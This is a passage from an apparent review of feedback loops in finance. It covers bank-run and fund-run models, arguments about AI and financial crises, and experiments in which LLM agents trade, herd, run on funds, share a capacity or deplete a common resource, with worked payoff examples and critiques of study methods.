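Lenders may also abandon a sound borrower because they expect other lenders to leave. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) provides the standard model. A bank invests its depositors' money in projects that pay well if left to finish but return only the original investment if interrupted. Some depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank insures them all against this by paying those who withdraw early a little more than they deposited, at the expense of those who wait. It pays depositors in order of arrival until nothing is left.

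Suppose that 100 people deposit 1 each and that finished projects return 1.5 for each 1 invested. The bank promises 1.2 to anyone who leaves early, and 25 people really need to. If n people leave, each person who waits receives

1.5 × (100 − 1.2n)/(100 − n)

| People who leave early (n) | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 1.20 |
| 60 | 1.05 |
| 75 | 0.60 |
| 84 or more | 0 |

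If only the 25 withdraw, everyone else does better by waiting. If more than 50 withdraw, waiting pays less than the promised 1.2, so everyone wants to withdraw. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that each agent's gain from withdrawing rises as others withdraw. In the example, the gain rises from −0.20 when 25 people withdraw to +0.60 when 75 do. It stops rising once the bank is empty, because people at the back of the queue get nothing.

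The model has two equilibria, a calm one and a run, and does not determine which will occur. Anything that makes depositors expect a run will start one. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and even sunspots. Measuring the loop gain in calm times would not warn of a run. Until the fiftieth person leaves, one more withdrawal gives nobody else a reason to go, so the measured gain would be zero until everybody runs.

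The same reasoning applies to any firm that funds slow-selling assets with short-term loans. A lender who expects the others not to renew may do best to refuse as well, even when the firm would survive if they all renewed.

Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, found a way to predict whether a run will happen. In their version of the model, each depositor receives a private, slightly inaccurate signal of how likely the bank's projects are to succeed. Someone with a very bad signal withdraws whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly better signal suspects that others have had very bad ones, so withdraws too, and the same reasoning extends to depositors with progressively better signals. Someone with a very good signal stays whatever the others do, and similar reasoning extends from there to depositors with progressively worse signals.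 The two chains of reasoning meet at one critical value, and a run happens only if the bank's prospects are below it.

Many of these runs are still panics, because the depositors would have stayed if they had expected the others to stay. Runs also become more likely as the bank promises more to depositors who withdraw early. In the worked example, if the bank raises the promise from 1.2 to 1.3, withdrawing becomes better than waiting after about 31 withdrawals instead of 50.

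Both models take the form of the contract as given, so they may overstate how fragile banks have to be. Elamin calculates in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment* that Goldstein and Pauzner's contract is the best available only if depositors' preferences meet a certain condition, and that the best contract might not be prone to runs.

A limit on withdrawals, written into the contract, can remove the reason to run. If the bank in the example announces that it will stop paying after the fortieth withdrawal, those who wait are sure of at least 1.30. Nobody gains by running, so the bank never has to use the limit. But this works well only if the bank knows how many people will need their money. If 45 do, five of them get nothing when they need it. A government guarantee avoids this problem in the model, because the government can set the tax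 that pays for it after seeing how many people withdrew.

### Whether AI makes crises faster and more severe

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe by amplifying existing weaknesses in the financial system: leverage, the rush for cash under stress, and opacity about who is exposed to what. AI systems process information better than people, draw on common data and act quickly, in markets where investors already gain by leaving before others do. According to *AI financial crises*, a VoxEU column on the argument, stress that might once have unfolded over days or weeks can now unfold in minutes or hours.

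A faster crisis does more damage only if whatever would stop the fall cannot keep up. In the formula s/(1 − g), the final fall is the same whether each round of selling takes a day or a second. For the funds at half depth, a 2% shock ends as a fall of 10%. Suppose outside buyers need a day to raise money and stop the fall. They arrive when the price is down 3.6% if each round of selling also takes a day, but after almost the whole 10% fall if a round takes a minute. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want authorities to build crisis facilities that work automatically and to link their own AI systems directly to those of private firms.

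Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, in a policy note based on a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, agree that speed and similar models could worsen the effects of leverage. But they think that adjusting existing tools, such as capital and liquidity requirements, is probably enough.

The main counterargument is that better-informed agents absorb shocks, and the VoxEU column accepts that AI could stabilise markets. The models above suggest that this depends on what the agents know. Lenders who know what an asset is worth lower their margins when its price falls below that value, so an AI system that values assets more accurately should damp the margin spiral. But in Goldstein and Pauzner's model, depositors can know the bank's prospects almost perfectly and still run, because each fears that the others will withdraw. An AI system that predicts others' withdrawals more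 accurately has more reason to withdraw before them.

Variety among agents also helps if enough of them don't react. If 50 of the 100 depositors always stayed, waiting would never pay less than 1.20, and the rest would have no reason to run. World Commerce Review's *AI and stability* argues for keeping people involved because they differ more from one another than AI systems do and can steady a market after an unforeseen shock. It predicts that three vendors will dominate AI-based financial analysis, which would leave most firms with the same view of the risks. Danielsson's 2026 lecture slides still list reliance on the same few models among the main dangers, along with AI systems that manage firms' cash.

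Correlated AI and leverage could each cause a crash in which many firms lose money together. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes distinguishing them by how much returns differ between firms of the same kind. Forced selling by leveraged firms should widen these differences under stress, because firms reduce their debts at different speeds. Errors from shared models should leave the differences among AI-using firms about the same in calm and stress. Among firms that had not adopted AI, the variance of the differences was 1.41 times as large under stress as in calm, which fits forced selling. A ratio near 1 among AI users would be weaker evidence for shared errors than it looks, since firms that adopt AI may also borrow less or hold assets that are easier to sell.

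Much of the argument about AI assumes that AI systems are rational maximising agents, as depositors are in the run models. Danielsson and Uthemann make this assumption in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), and infer that AI systems dealing with one another would probably face the same pre-emptive runs and multiple equilibria as people do. They also note that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, so a system that learns from past data has few examples. An LLM agent in charge of a firm's cash might withdraw the money at the first rumour, after fifty others have withdrawn theirs, or not at all, depending on its training and on whether its instructions put the firm's survival first.

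## Laboratory markets with people and with language models

Experiments can test whether an LLM agent would run at the first rumour. In a laboratory market, researchers set the rule that turns actions into prices or payoffs, then change one feature of it or who takes part. Economists ran such markets with people for decades before anyone ran them with language models.

### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

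Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared amplifying and damping feedback of the same strength. Participants sat in groups of six and forecast a price fifty times. They did no trading. A computer turned the average forecast into the price and paid each participant for accuracy. Some groups had the amplifying rule

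price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random shock

and others had the damping rule

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + a small random shock

Participants never saw the formula. Both rules have the same stable price, 60, but the loop gain is +0.95 in one and −0.95 in the other. If everyone repeated the last price, both markets would halve their distance from 60 about every 14 rounds.

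In the markets with people, the price under damping feedback jumped about for a few rounds and then stayed close to 60. Under amplifying feedback, the price in most groups rose and fell slowly around 60 and was still doing so at the end, although people in these groups agreed with one another sooner than those under damping feedback.

The size of the errors explains this. Suppose all six participants forecast 70. Under the amplifying rule the price is then 69.5, so everyone is nearly right and has no reason to reconsider. Under the damping rule it is 50.5, and everyone learns that 70 was badly wrong. Amplifying feedback therefore rewards people for agreeing with one another, even on a price far from 60.

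The amplifying market also rewards following trends. If everyone expects the last price change to repeat in full, the price in this market moves in slowly fading waves about 29 rounds long. In the damping market, the price swings further every round, even if everyone expects only a thirtieth of the last change to repeat. Trend followers there earn almost nothing and soon stop following trends. The theory of retraining treated a loop gain between −1 and 1 as safe, but it assumed that learners fit only the latest data, and forecasting from trends can add instability.

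LLM agents have since taken part in experiments of this kind. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans* (2025), their forecasts were not strictly rational and varied less than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026) recreated a related laboratory market, again with six agents and fifty periods, and found that behaviour differed widely between models.

### Bubbles in an asset whose value everyone can work out

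*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced the standard experiment on bubbles. Participants start with cash and shares and trade for 15 or 30 periods. After each period every share pays a random dividend, and everyone knows the odds. If the average dividend is 24 cents and 15 periods remain, a share is worth $3.60, and its value falls by 24 cents each period. Nobody has inside information, so the only reason to pay much more than a share is worth is the hope of selling it to someone else at a higher price. Even so, 14 of the 22 experiments produced a bubble followed by a crash. Bubbles were less common among experienced traders, but they still occurred.

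*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) adapts this design for LLM agents. Twenty copies of one model each start with 100 in cash and four shares, and trade for 20 periods after three practice periods. Each period, cash earns 5% interest and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, 0.7 on average. The experimenters buy back all shares at a fixed price at the end. These terms keep the value of a share constant at 0.7/0.05 = 14. In each period the agents write down their plans, forecast the price at several dates and submit orders. They keep their notes for the next period.

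Averaged over all models, the price rose above 14 early on and later fell back. Ouyang and Sui traced the rise to extrapolation. After a price increase, agents expected further increases, and they gave more weight to recent changes than to older ones. An extra 10% on the latest return raised the forecast return by about 1% for the current period and by about 6% over ten periods. The agents also acted on their forecasts far more readily than human investors do. One reason may be that the forecast is already part of the text from which the model generates its order. When bids exceeded offers in one period, the price tended to rise in the next, as Smith and colleagues had found with people. This rise then raised the agents' next forecasts.

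Agents were also more likely to sell shares that had gained value since they bought them, which economists call the disposition effect. This habit worked against the first because selling after a price rise dampens the rise. Whether a bubble forms depends on which habit is stronger.

The averages conceal enormous differences between models. The typical distance here is the square root of the mean squared error:

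| Model in all 20 seats | Mean squared error | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 |

Even within the Llama family, one model priced the share almost perfectly while the other was typically off by three quarters of the share's value. So it makes little sense to ask whether LLM traders in general cause bubbles. The estimates of extrapolation pool all the models, but they mostly reflect the markets where prices moved, because a price stuck at 14 gives agents no trend to extrapolate.

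Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with 12 copies of each of two models. Mixing DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o Mini gave a much smaller bubble than GPT-4o Mini produced alone. But some other mixtures did about as badly as the worse of their two models did alone, so adding a more stable model does not always stabilise the market. Changing the prompts had a clearer effect. Telling agents to avoid particular biases made bubbles significantly smaller, and encouraging those biases made bubbles larger.

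An earlier study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning et al., 2025), found that LLM agents usually traded near the asset's true value in a setting where people produce bubbles. The agents also ended with more similar portfolios than people do. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since the results from several of Ouyang and Sui's models would have supported the earlier study's conclusion.

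### Following the crowd or a private signal

In the bubble markets, all traders have the same information. Other experiments give each trader a separate clue and test whether traders ignore it to copy others, which economists call herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated one of these experiments with LLM agents. They compared the results with those of 32 finance professionals in London, whom Cipriani and Guarino had tested for a 2009 paper.

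The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns in a random order. Each receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. The others see the trade but not the signal. After every trade, a computer acting as market maker resets the price to the asset's expected value, given the trades so far. Before each turn, all the traders state what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one, so the researchers can see whether the signal affects their decisions.

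In one version, everyone knows that all traders have signals. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 after one purchase. A trader with a blue signal should then value the asset at 50 and sell, while one with a white signal should value it at about 84 and buy. The price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so traders gain nothing by copying them.

In another version, herding can be profitable. The market maker's formula is based on only a 15% chance that anyone has information, so two purchases in a row raise the price only to about 58. But a trader who has received a signal knows that the information exists and that the buyers very probably had it too. That trader should value the asset at about 69 under Hansen and Lee's formulas, even with a blue signal, and should therefore buy.

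Hansen and Lee averaged the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Across versions of the experiment, the agents followed their signals in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. In the version where traders gain nothing by copying others, the figures were 61% and 46%. Counting decisions that followed one signal and made no trade on the other raises these figures to 90% and 65%. Cascades, in which traders ignore their signals and act on others' trades, made up 0–9% of the agents' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When agents did this, they traded against the trend.

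These figures measure how often the agents followed their own signals, which is not always good judgement. The agents' written explanations showed that they gave too little weight to what others' trades revealed, and they sometimes missed profitable chances to herd. When Hansen and Lee explained in the prompt when herding was optimal, the agents disregarded their signals more often where doing so was profitable, but they remained reluctant to herd. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) treats agents' ability to infer what other traders know from those traders' orders as an open question and tests it in a separate prediction market.

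The agents' good record also depended on how the information was presented. Showing good news in green and bad news in red made little difference. But when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the models gave very few rational responses, even though the instructions stated what each colour meant.

Each trader's signal is drawn separately, which matters more for feedback loops because traders who follow their own signals then act differently from one another. LLM agents that read the same news feed would all get the same signal, and could sell together without herding. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave this problem aside, so their results provide little evidence about correlated action.

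### Leaving a fund before the others

*Ex Machina*, a May 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a fund game in which other agents' actions directly reduce an agent's payoff. The game is a version of the run models in the previous section, with AI agents making the decisions.

A fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them always stay. The other 30 decide at the same moment whether to redeem their share for 1 or stay invested. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it can sell quickly only at a discount. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

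2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. An investor who stays therefore gets:

| Strength (θ) | No others redeem | 10 redeem | 20 redeem | 29 redeem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

Redeeming is better below a strength of 0.5 and staying is better above about 0.77, whatever the others do. In between, the best choice depends on how many others leave, and in theory either a full run or no run can occur.

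Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The Q-learners start out knowing nothing about the payoffs and play 500,000 rounds against one another, choosing at random often at first and less and less later. The researchers repeated this training 25 times. The LLM investors are 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1-0528. Each receives a description of the game, reasons about it in writing and decides once. The researchers ran three such rounds.

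When everyone knew θ and there was no risk of default, both kinds of agent made the right choice if the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong. At middling strengths, the Q-learners still all made the same choice, redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was above. This is the best rule for an investor who expects each of the others to redeem or stay with equal probability.

The 30 LLM investors split even though they had the same model and prompt, so a shared model does not guarantee correlated action. Anand and colleagues used another LLM to sort the investors' written reasoning by what they expected of the others. Investors stayed if their reasoning predicted that the others would stay. They redeemed if it predicted a run, treated each outcome as equally likely or prepared for the worst case. Poor arithmetic did not cause the split, since the investors calculated almost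 exactly how many redemptions would make staying a mistake. The problem has no single answer, and tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to lead copies to different answers.

#### Default risk and the hot stove

Anand and colleagues then changed how the fund pays without changing the average payoff. With probability θ, the fund now paid investors who stayed 2 per unit invested. Otherwise it defaulted and paid them nothing. The theory predicts no difference, because it assumes investors care only about the average. The LLM investors compared averages and behaved almost exactly as before. But the Q-learners now all redeemed up to a strength of about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

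The learning rule produces this result. At θ = 0.8, if nobody else leaves, staying pays 1.6 on average, against a certain 1 for redeeming. At the learning rate used, each default reduces the agent's stored value of staying by a tenth, so five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94. The chance of that in any five rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but the training is very long. Once the stored value is below 1, the agent redeems and finds out what staying would have paid only through its increasingly rare random choices. Psychologists of learning call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself once and then avoided cold stoves too. Every agent that leaves also makes staying less rewarding for the rest.

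Several further tests support this explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return stayed the same, the Q-learners stopped redeeming at a strength about 0.2 lower and no longer ran where staying was clearly better. Slower learning delayed the run but did not remove its cause, much as smaller steps only delay runaway growth in the retraining models. In a harsher version, where all investors could leave and the fund could run out of cash, the Q-learners redeemed up to a strength of about 0.95, even though redeeming was now also risky.

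#### Private signals

In the last variation, nobody sees θ. Each investor receives a private estimate of it that may be slightly too high or too low. As in Goldstein and Pauzner's bank model, theory then predicts that investors will redeem only if their estimate is below a single threshold, which is about 0.57 for this fund.

The LLM investors now all reasoned in the same way, each assuming that the others would follow a threshold. They made the same choice away from the threshold but still split near it. At θ = 0.55, in a round where estimates were off by up to 0.05, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, this time because their estimates differed.

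The working paper shows that the Q-learners do respond to private signals, although the summary article *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) calls them unresponsive. With estimates accurate to within 0.01 and no default risk, they stayed close to the theoretical threshold. With errors of up to 0.05, they redeemed more than theory predicts and settled into lasting partial runs. Agents with low estimates left, which reduced the payoff to those who stayed, so some of them learned to leave too. Unlike the LLM investors, the Q-learners did not gain a common way to reason from the signals.

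It is uncertain how well the remedy would work outside the game. The prompt gives the range of θ and the exact distribution of the errors, and some of the LLM investors recognised the problem as a standard one in game theory. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement when agents don't know how the signals arise. They also found that LLM investors redeemed less when the prompt referred only to actions A and B instead of money and funds. They suggest that mentioning money makes the model more risk-averse, but their finding that adding a risk of total loss barely changed the model's choices is some evidence against this.

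### Why the studies disagree about herding

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. Hansen and Lee's traders buy or sell once and cannot resell, so their profit depends on whether the asset turns out to be worth 0 or 100. Other traders' enthusiasm is useful to them only as information about that value. In a bubble market, an agent can profit from an overpriced share by selling it to someone more optimistic, so others' enthusiasm is itself a reason to buy. In the fund game, others' departures reduce the payoff from staying, even for an agent who learns nothing from them. A model that does not herd in Hansen and Lee's task might well join a bubble in a resale market or a run in the fund game.

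Incentives differ too. The professionals in Cipriani and Guarino's experiment took home real money, while for an LLM agent profit is only a goal stated in a prompt. Ouyang and Sui's agents earn a bonus for every forecast close to the market price, whether or not the price makes sense. Over a full session, the bonuses could total about 300 units, roughly twice the value of an agent's starting cash and shares. Heemeijer and colleagues' participants also earned money for predicting the price, and they quickly agreed on poor prices.

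The agents also differ in how they learn. Q-learners respond to the payoffs they have received, so a rare disaster can dominate their behaviour. DeepSeek R1 calculated an average payoff from the odds stated in its prompt, and never went through a default. LLM agents that remember past results may fall somewhere between the two. Ouyang and Sui's agents carried price histories and notes from one period to the next, and they chased trends. But no experiment here gave the same model the same task with and without memory.

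### What short games leave out

Some of these games contain only part of a feedback loop. The LLM investors in the fund game decide once, all at the same time, so none can react to an earlier withdrawal. Hansen and Lee's traders can react to earlier trades, but only for eight turns. The forecasting and bubble markets run longer, and their prices affect later actions. However, they have only six to 24 participants, and most of the LLM markets consist of copies of a single model.

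Ouyang and Sui's agents also can't borrow money or sell shares they don't own, so lenders can't force them to sell and they can't bet against a bubble. Forced sales caused most of the damage in the leverage models. A bubble that only deflates in the laboratory could bankrupt traders if they had borrowed to buy shares.

The other omission follows from fixing the environment's rule. In the fund game, the discount on a quick sale is the same however much the fund sells. Real buyers may withdraw as the selling continues, which would increase the discount. If the fund had to sell assets worth 1.35 instead of 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, the fund strength above which staying invested is always better would rise from about 0.77 to 0.97, and almost any fund could face a run. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) models both the depositors and the bank as LLM agents. The depositors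 decide in every round whether to withdraw, and the bank can respond by proposing measures to stop a run and publicising them.

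## Experiments in which AI agents share a limited resource

Investors in the fund game decided only once, but agents that share a network link, a charging station or a fishing ground use it repeatedly, so they can react to what they did together last time. Researchers have tested AI agents with two kinds of shared resource. A capacity, such as a link that carries six requests a minute, can overload but is fully available again in the next round. A stock, such as fish in a lake, regrows from whatever the agents leave, so they can use it up permanently.

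### The El Farol bar and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur posed the best-known capacity problem in 1994 and named it after the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. Every week, each of N people decides whether to go to the bar. Going is better than staying home if the bar is not too crowded, and worse if it is. People can't consult one another beforehand, and they know only how many came in earlier weeks.

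When everyone acts on the same forecast of how crowded a shared resource will be, their actions make the forecast wrong. Suppose that 100 people share a bar with room for 60 and all expect last week's attendance to repeat. Everyone goes after a quiet week and nobody goes after a crowded one, so attendance swings between 100 and 0. The feedback is damping, because a crowded week lowers the next week's attendance, but it is strong enough to overshoot.

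Arthur gave each person several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week", and let them use whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance then fluctuated widely around the bar's capacity. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) explain in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* that the variety of rules keeps the population from settling into a regular cycle.

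Challet and Zhang later reduced the problem to the minority game. An odd number of agents choose between two options, and those who choose the less popular one win. Each agent remembers the last M results and has a few lookup tables, each of which gives a choice for every possible history. It uses the table that would have done best so far. If M is 3, there are 8 possible histories and 256 possible tables, so among a thousand agents many must have tables in common, and agents using the same table make the same choice.

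People find these games hard too. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reviews human experiments in which attendance oscillated, often reached extremes and rarely settled at an equilibrium.

### How well coin flips do

Random choice is a useful baseline. Suppose seven agents share a capacity of 3 and each requests one unit with probability 3/7, so that average demand equals capacity. If they choose independently, demand exceeds capacity 35% of the time. If a single random draw decides for all seven, average demand is still 3, but the system is overloaded 43% of the time and idle the rest.

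The shared coin also causes larger overloads. Each one exceeds capacity by four requests, whereas nearly two thirds of the overloads from separate coins exceed it by only one. Averaged over all rounds, excess demand is 1.7 units with the shared coin and 0.5 with separate ones. The shared coin also makes the variance of total demand seven times as high, because it reduces the effective number of agents from seven to one.

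Counting overloads can hide this effect. With a capacity of 1 and a request probability of 1/7, the shared coin overloads the system 14% of the time, compared with 26% for separate coins, but each overload with the shared coin exceeds capacity by six requests.

### LLM agents that request too often

Mori and Johnson had three or four LLM agents play a game in which each agent decided every round whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of 1 or 2 units. The agents knew the capacity and the size of the group, and saw total demand for the last five to ten rounds. An agent won a point if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it didn't request one and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. Most prompts also gave the agent a personality, such as cautious or optimistic. There were 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each.

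If four agents share a system with a capacity of 2 and each flips a coin to decide whether to use it, they overload it 31% of the time. Groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it 53.8% of the time, and groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so 72.5% of the time.

The comparison favours the coins, however, because Mori and Johnson set them to match average demand to capacity but told the LLM agents to win as many points as possible. The scoring rule encourages requests by penalising agents that hold back when the system does not overload. If all four agents request at random with a probability of about 0.65, none can gain by changing its own probability, and the system overloads 57% of the time. The smaller models did about as well as these self-interested random players, and only the larger models did clearly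 worse.

The LLM agents in Mori and Johnson's study seem to have overloaded the system mainly because they requested too often, although Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reason alike and therefore act together. In groups of three whose members shared a personality, the study's measure of independence was at least 2.88, where 3 means that the agents' requests were uncorrelated. Four agents that each request 74% of the time would overload the system in about 72.5% of rounds even if they acted independently. Nearly half of all the agents in the study belonged to a cluster that requested in 85% of rounds on average and rarely got anything. Three agents requested every time and never succeeded.

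The prompt had a larger effect than the size of the model. In these groups of three, all with larger models and a capacity of 1, the overload rates were:

| Personality in the prompt | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |
| Separate coins, probability 1/3 | 26% |
| Separate coins, probability 1/2 | 50% |

That is a range of 64 percentage points, compared with a difference of 19 between smaller and larger models. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and other settings also differed between the runs with smaller and larger models, and they give no margins of error for the comparison.

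The 72.5% figure may also be inconsistent with the clustering results, unless it comes from other runs. If four agents overload the system in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with groups of four belonged to a cluster that averaged 21%.

### Capacity per agent

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the capacity from 1 to 6 for seven agents. These ran on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters (GPT-2 appeared twice), far below the size of current commercial systems. The models didn't reason about the game. Each received a list of recent demand figures and gave probabilities for the next number. Outside code added up the probabilities of the numbers that were within capacity, giving x, the model's estimate that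 there would be room. The agent then requested a unit with probability

dx + (1 − d)(1 − x)

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast and one with d = 0 does the opposite. In the more elaborate populations, agents adjusted d according to their results, and in the most elaborate they also formed groups with similar dispositions.

Johnson found that the elaborate populations overloaded the system more than the simplest one when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less when capacity was higher. At a capacity of 1, the most elaborate population overloaded the system 91.5% of the time. Forming groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce and increased it when capacity was plentiful.

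The simplest population, which the paper lists as identical language models, is in fact a calculation for separate coins set to match the capacity. The language models never learn the capacity. The initial dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so if the models' forecasts agree, the average probability of a request is exactly ½, whatever the forecast. Johnson also reports that average demand in the group-forming population stayed around 3 to 4 even when much more capacity was available. Fair coins behave in the same way:

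| Capacity for 7 agents | Overload, coins matched to capacity | Overload, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between capacities 3 and 4, where Johnson's populations also switch order, and 94% is close to the 91.5% he measured. Much of the apparent effect of sophistication may therefore come from comparing agents that ignore capacity with coins whose odds depend on it. The fair coins produce little overload at high capacity, but they leave nearly half the capacity unused when it is 6.

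Johnson concludes that a city where seven electric cars share two charging stations should give all the cars identical, cheap software. This would achieve the 32% in the table only if each car's software randomised independently, with the right probability. Identical programs that respond to the same data in the same way would behave like the shared coin.

### A resource provider that reacts

Polenakis and colleagues turn the bar in Arthur's problem, which is passive in the original, into a player that sets its own prices and goes bankrupt if its profit stays too low. Customers gain from a visit only if it is worth more to them than the price, and they learn about crowding from the people they see there. The bar can't observe customers' preferences, so it has to learn how attendance responds to price.

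The bar's discounts add another feedback loop. In one example from Polenakis and colleagues, the bar offers a discount, too many customers come, and those who had a bad evening stay away the following week. Income falls, so the bar offers another discount. The researchers suggest that this cycle might die down if the bar and its customers both learn slowly, but could continue or become chaotic if they learn fast. Customers also learn from a biased sample, because they see only the evenings they attend.

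Bankruptcy in this model is a form of withdrawal, since everyone loses the resource. A higher price might therefore leave customers better off in the long run if it keeps the bar open, although a bar with no competitors may charge more than it needs to. Nobody has run the model to test these arguments. Polenakis and colleagues present no simulation or data, and they say they assume convergence without having proved it.

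### A stock that can run out

When agents share a stock, the damage from overuse accumulates. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become a common starting point for research on LLM agents that share a resource. The agents fish a lake, graze a pasture or pollute a river. They decide how much to take, discuss the result and decide again, for up to 12 simulated months. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the stock starts at its maximum of 100 units. Whatever remains after each harvest doubles, up to that maximum, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

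Five agents can each take 10 units a month forever, since the remaining 50 doubles back to 100. If each takes 11 instead, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and the next harvest exhausts it. By then they have taken 195 units in total, compared with 600 over 12 months at 10 each. The growth rule amplifies the error even if the agents don't react to anything, because every missing unit would have become two.

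Piatti and colleagues found that most models exhausted the resource, often in the first month, and that even the best model sustained it in no more than 54% of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. An agent that treats its environment as fixed does not work out what would happen if every agent took as much as it is about to take. GovSim has an optional hint that gives the agent this information.

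### Draining a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents would preserve a shared energy reserve that their own future supply depended on. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed one household's electricity. Each household produced 7.25 kWh by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so the four were 11 kWh short in total. The agents could take energy from the reserve, contribute to it, store energy privately or switch off some appliances. If the reserve ran out, they had to use the public grid.

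The prompt gave each agent the goal of maintaining its own supply for as long as the simulation lasted. It included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. Agents could see the reserve's level and expected inflow, but not what others took. They could not communicate, and they were not told that there would be 24 rounds.

The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30. When it holds S and can hold K, it regains

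r × S × (1 − S/K)

each day. This is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. The researchers changed r so that peak renewal was either above, equal to or below the 11 kWh that the households lacked. They then measured how far, on average, the reserve fell short of the half-full level, and compared the results with two calculated benchmarks:

- The planner benchmark finds one policy for all four households that gives the group the best service over time.
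- The open-access benchmark lets each household pursue its own best service and ignore the effect on the others. Both benchmarks count service one round later as worth γ times as much as service now.

| Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Open access, γ = 0.90 | Planner or open access, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
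| 1.1 | 13% | 24% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 39% | 46% | 58% | 58% | 0% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy until demand exceeded peak renewal, then drained it. Each model was run ten times with demand at 1.2 times peak renewal, and the reserve was nearly empty by the end of 29 of the 30 runs. On average, households bought more than 93% of their grid electricity in the last 12 rounds.

A small shortage caused this. At 1.2 the reserve could regain 9.17 kWh a day, so each household needed to save or contribute about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of its nightly demand. But if the households take the full 11 kWh every night, the reserve shrinks, renews more slowly as a result, and is empty after ten rounds, even without wear. The LLM agents delayed the collapse to between 14 and 20 rounds on average but did not prevent it.

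The planner benchmark shows that the models could have prevented the depletion with the actions available to them. In the open-access benchmark, households that care only about themselves still preserve the reserve if they give enough weight to the future, so selfishness alone does not explain the failure. At γ = 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts for 60% as much as service now, and the reserve survives. At γ = 0.90, it counts for 35%, and the reserve runs down about as far as it did with Grok. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim that the models discount the future at this rate, since poor planning or a misunderstanding of renewal could produce the same result. The benchmarks consider only policies that use constant fractions, such as always requesting the same share of unmet demand, so a more sophisticated selfish strategy might lead to a different result.

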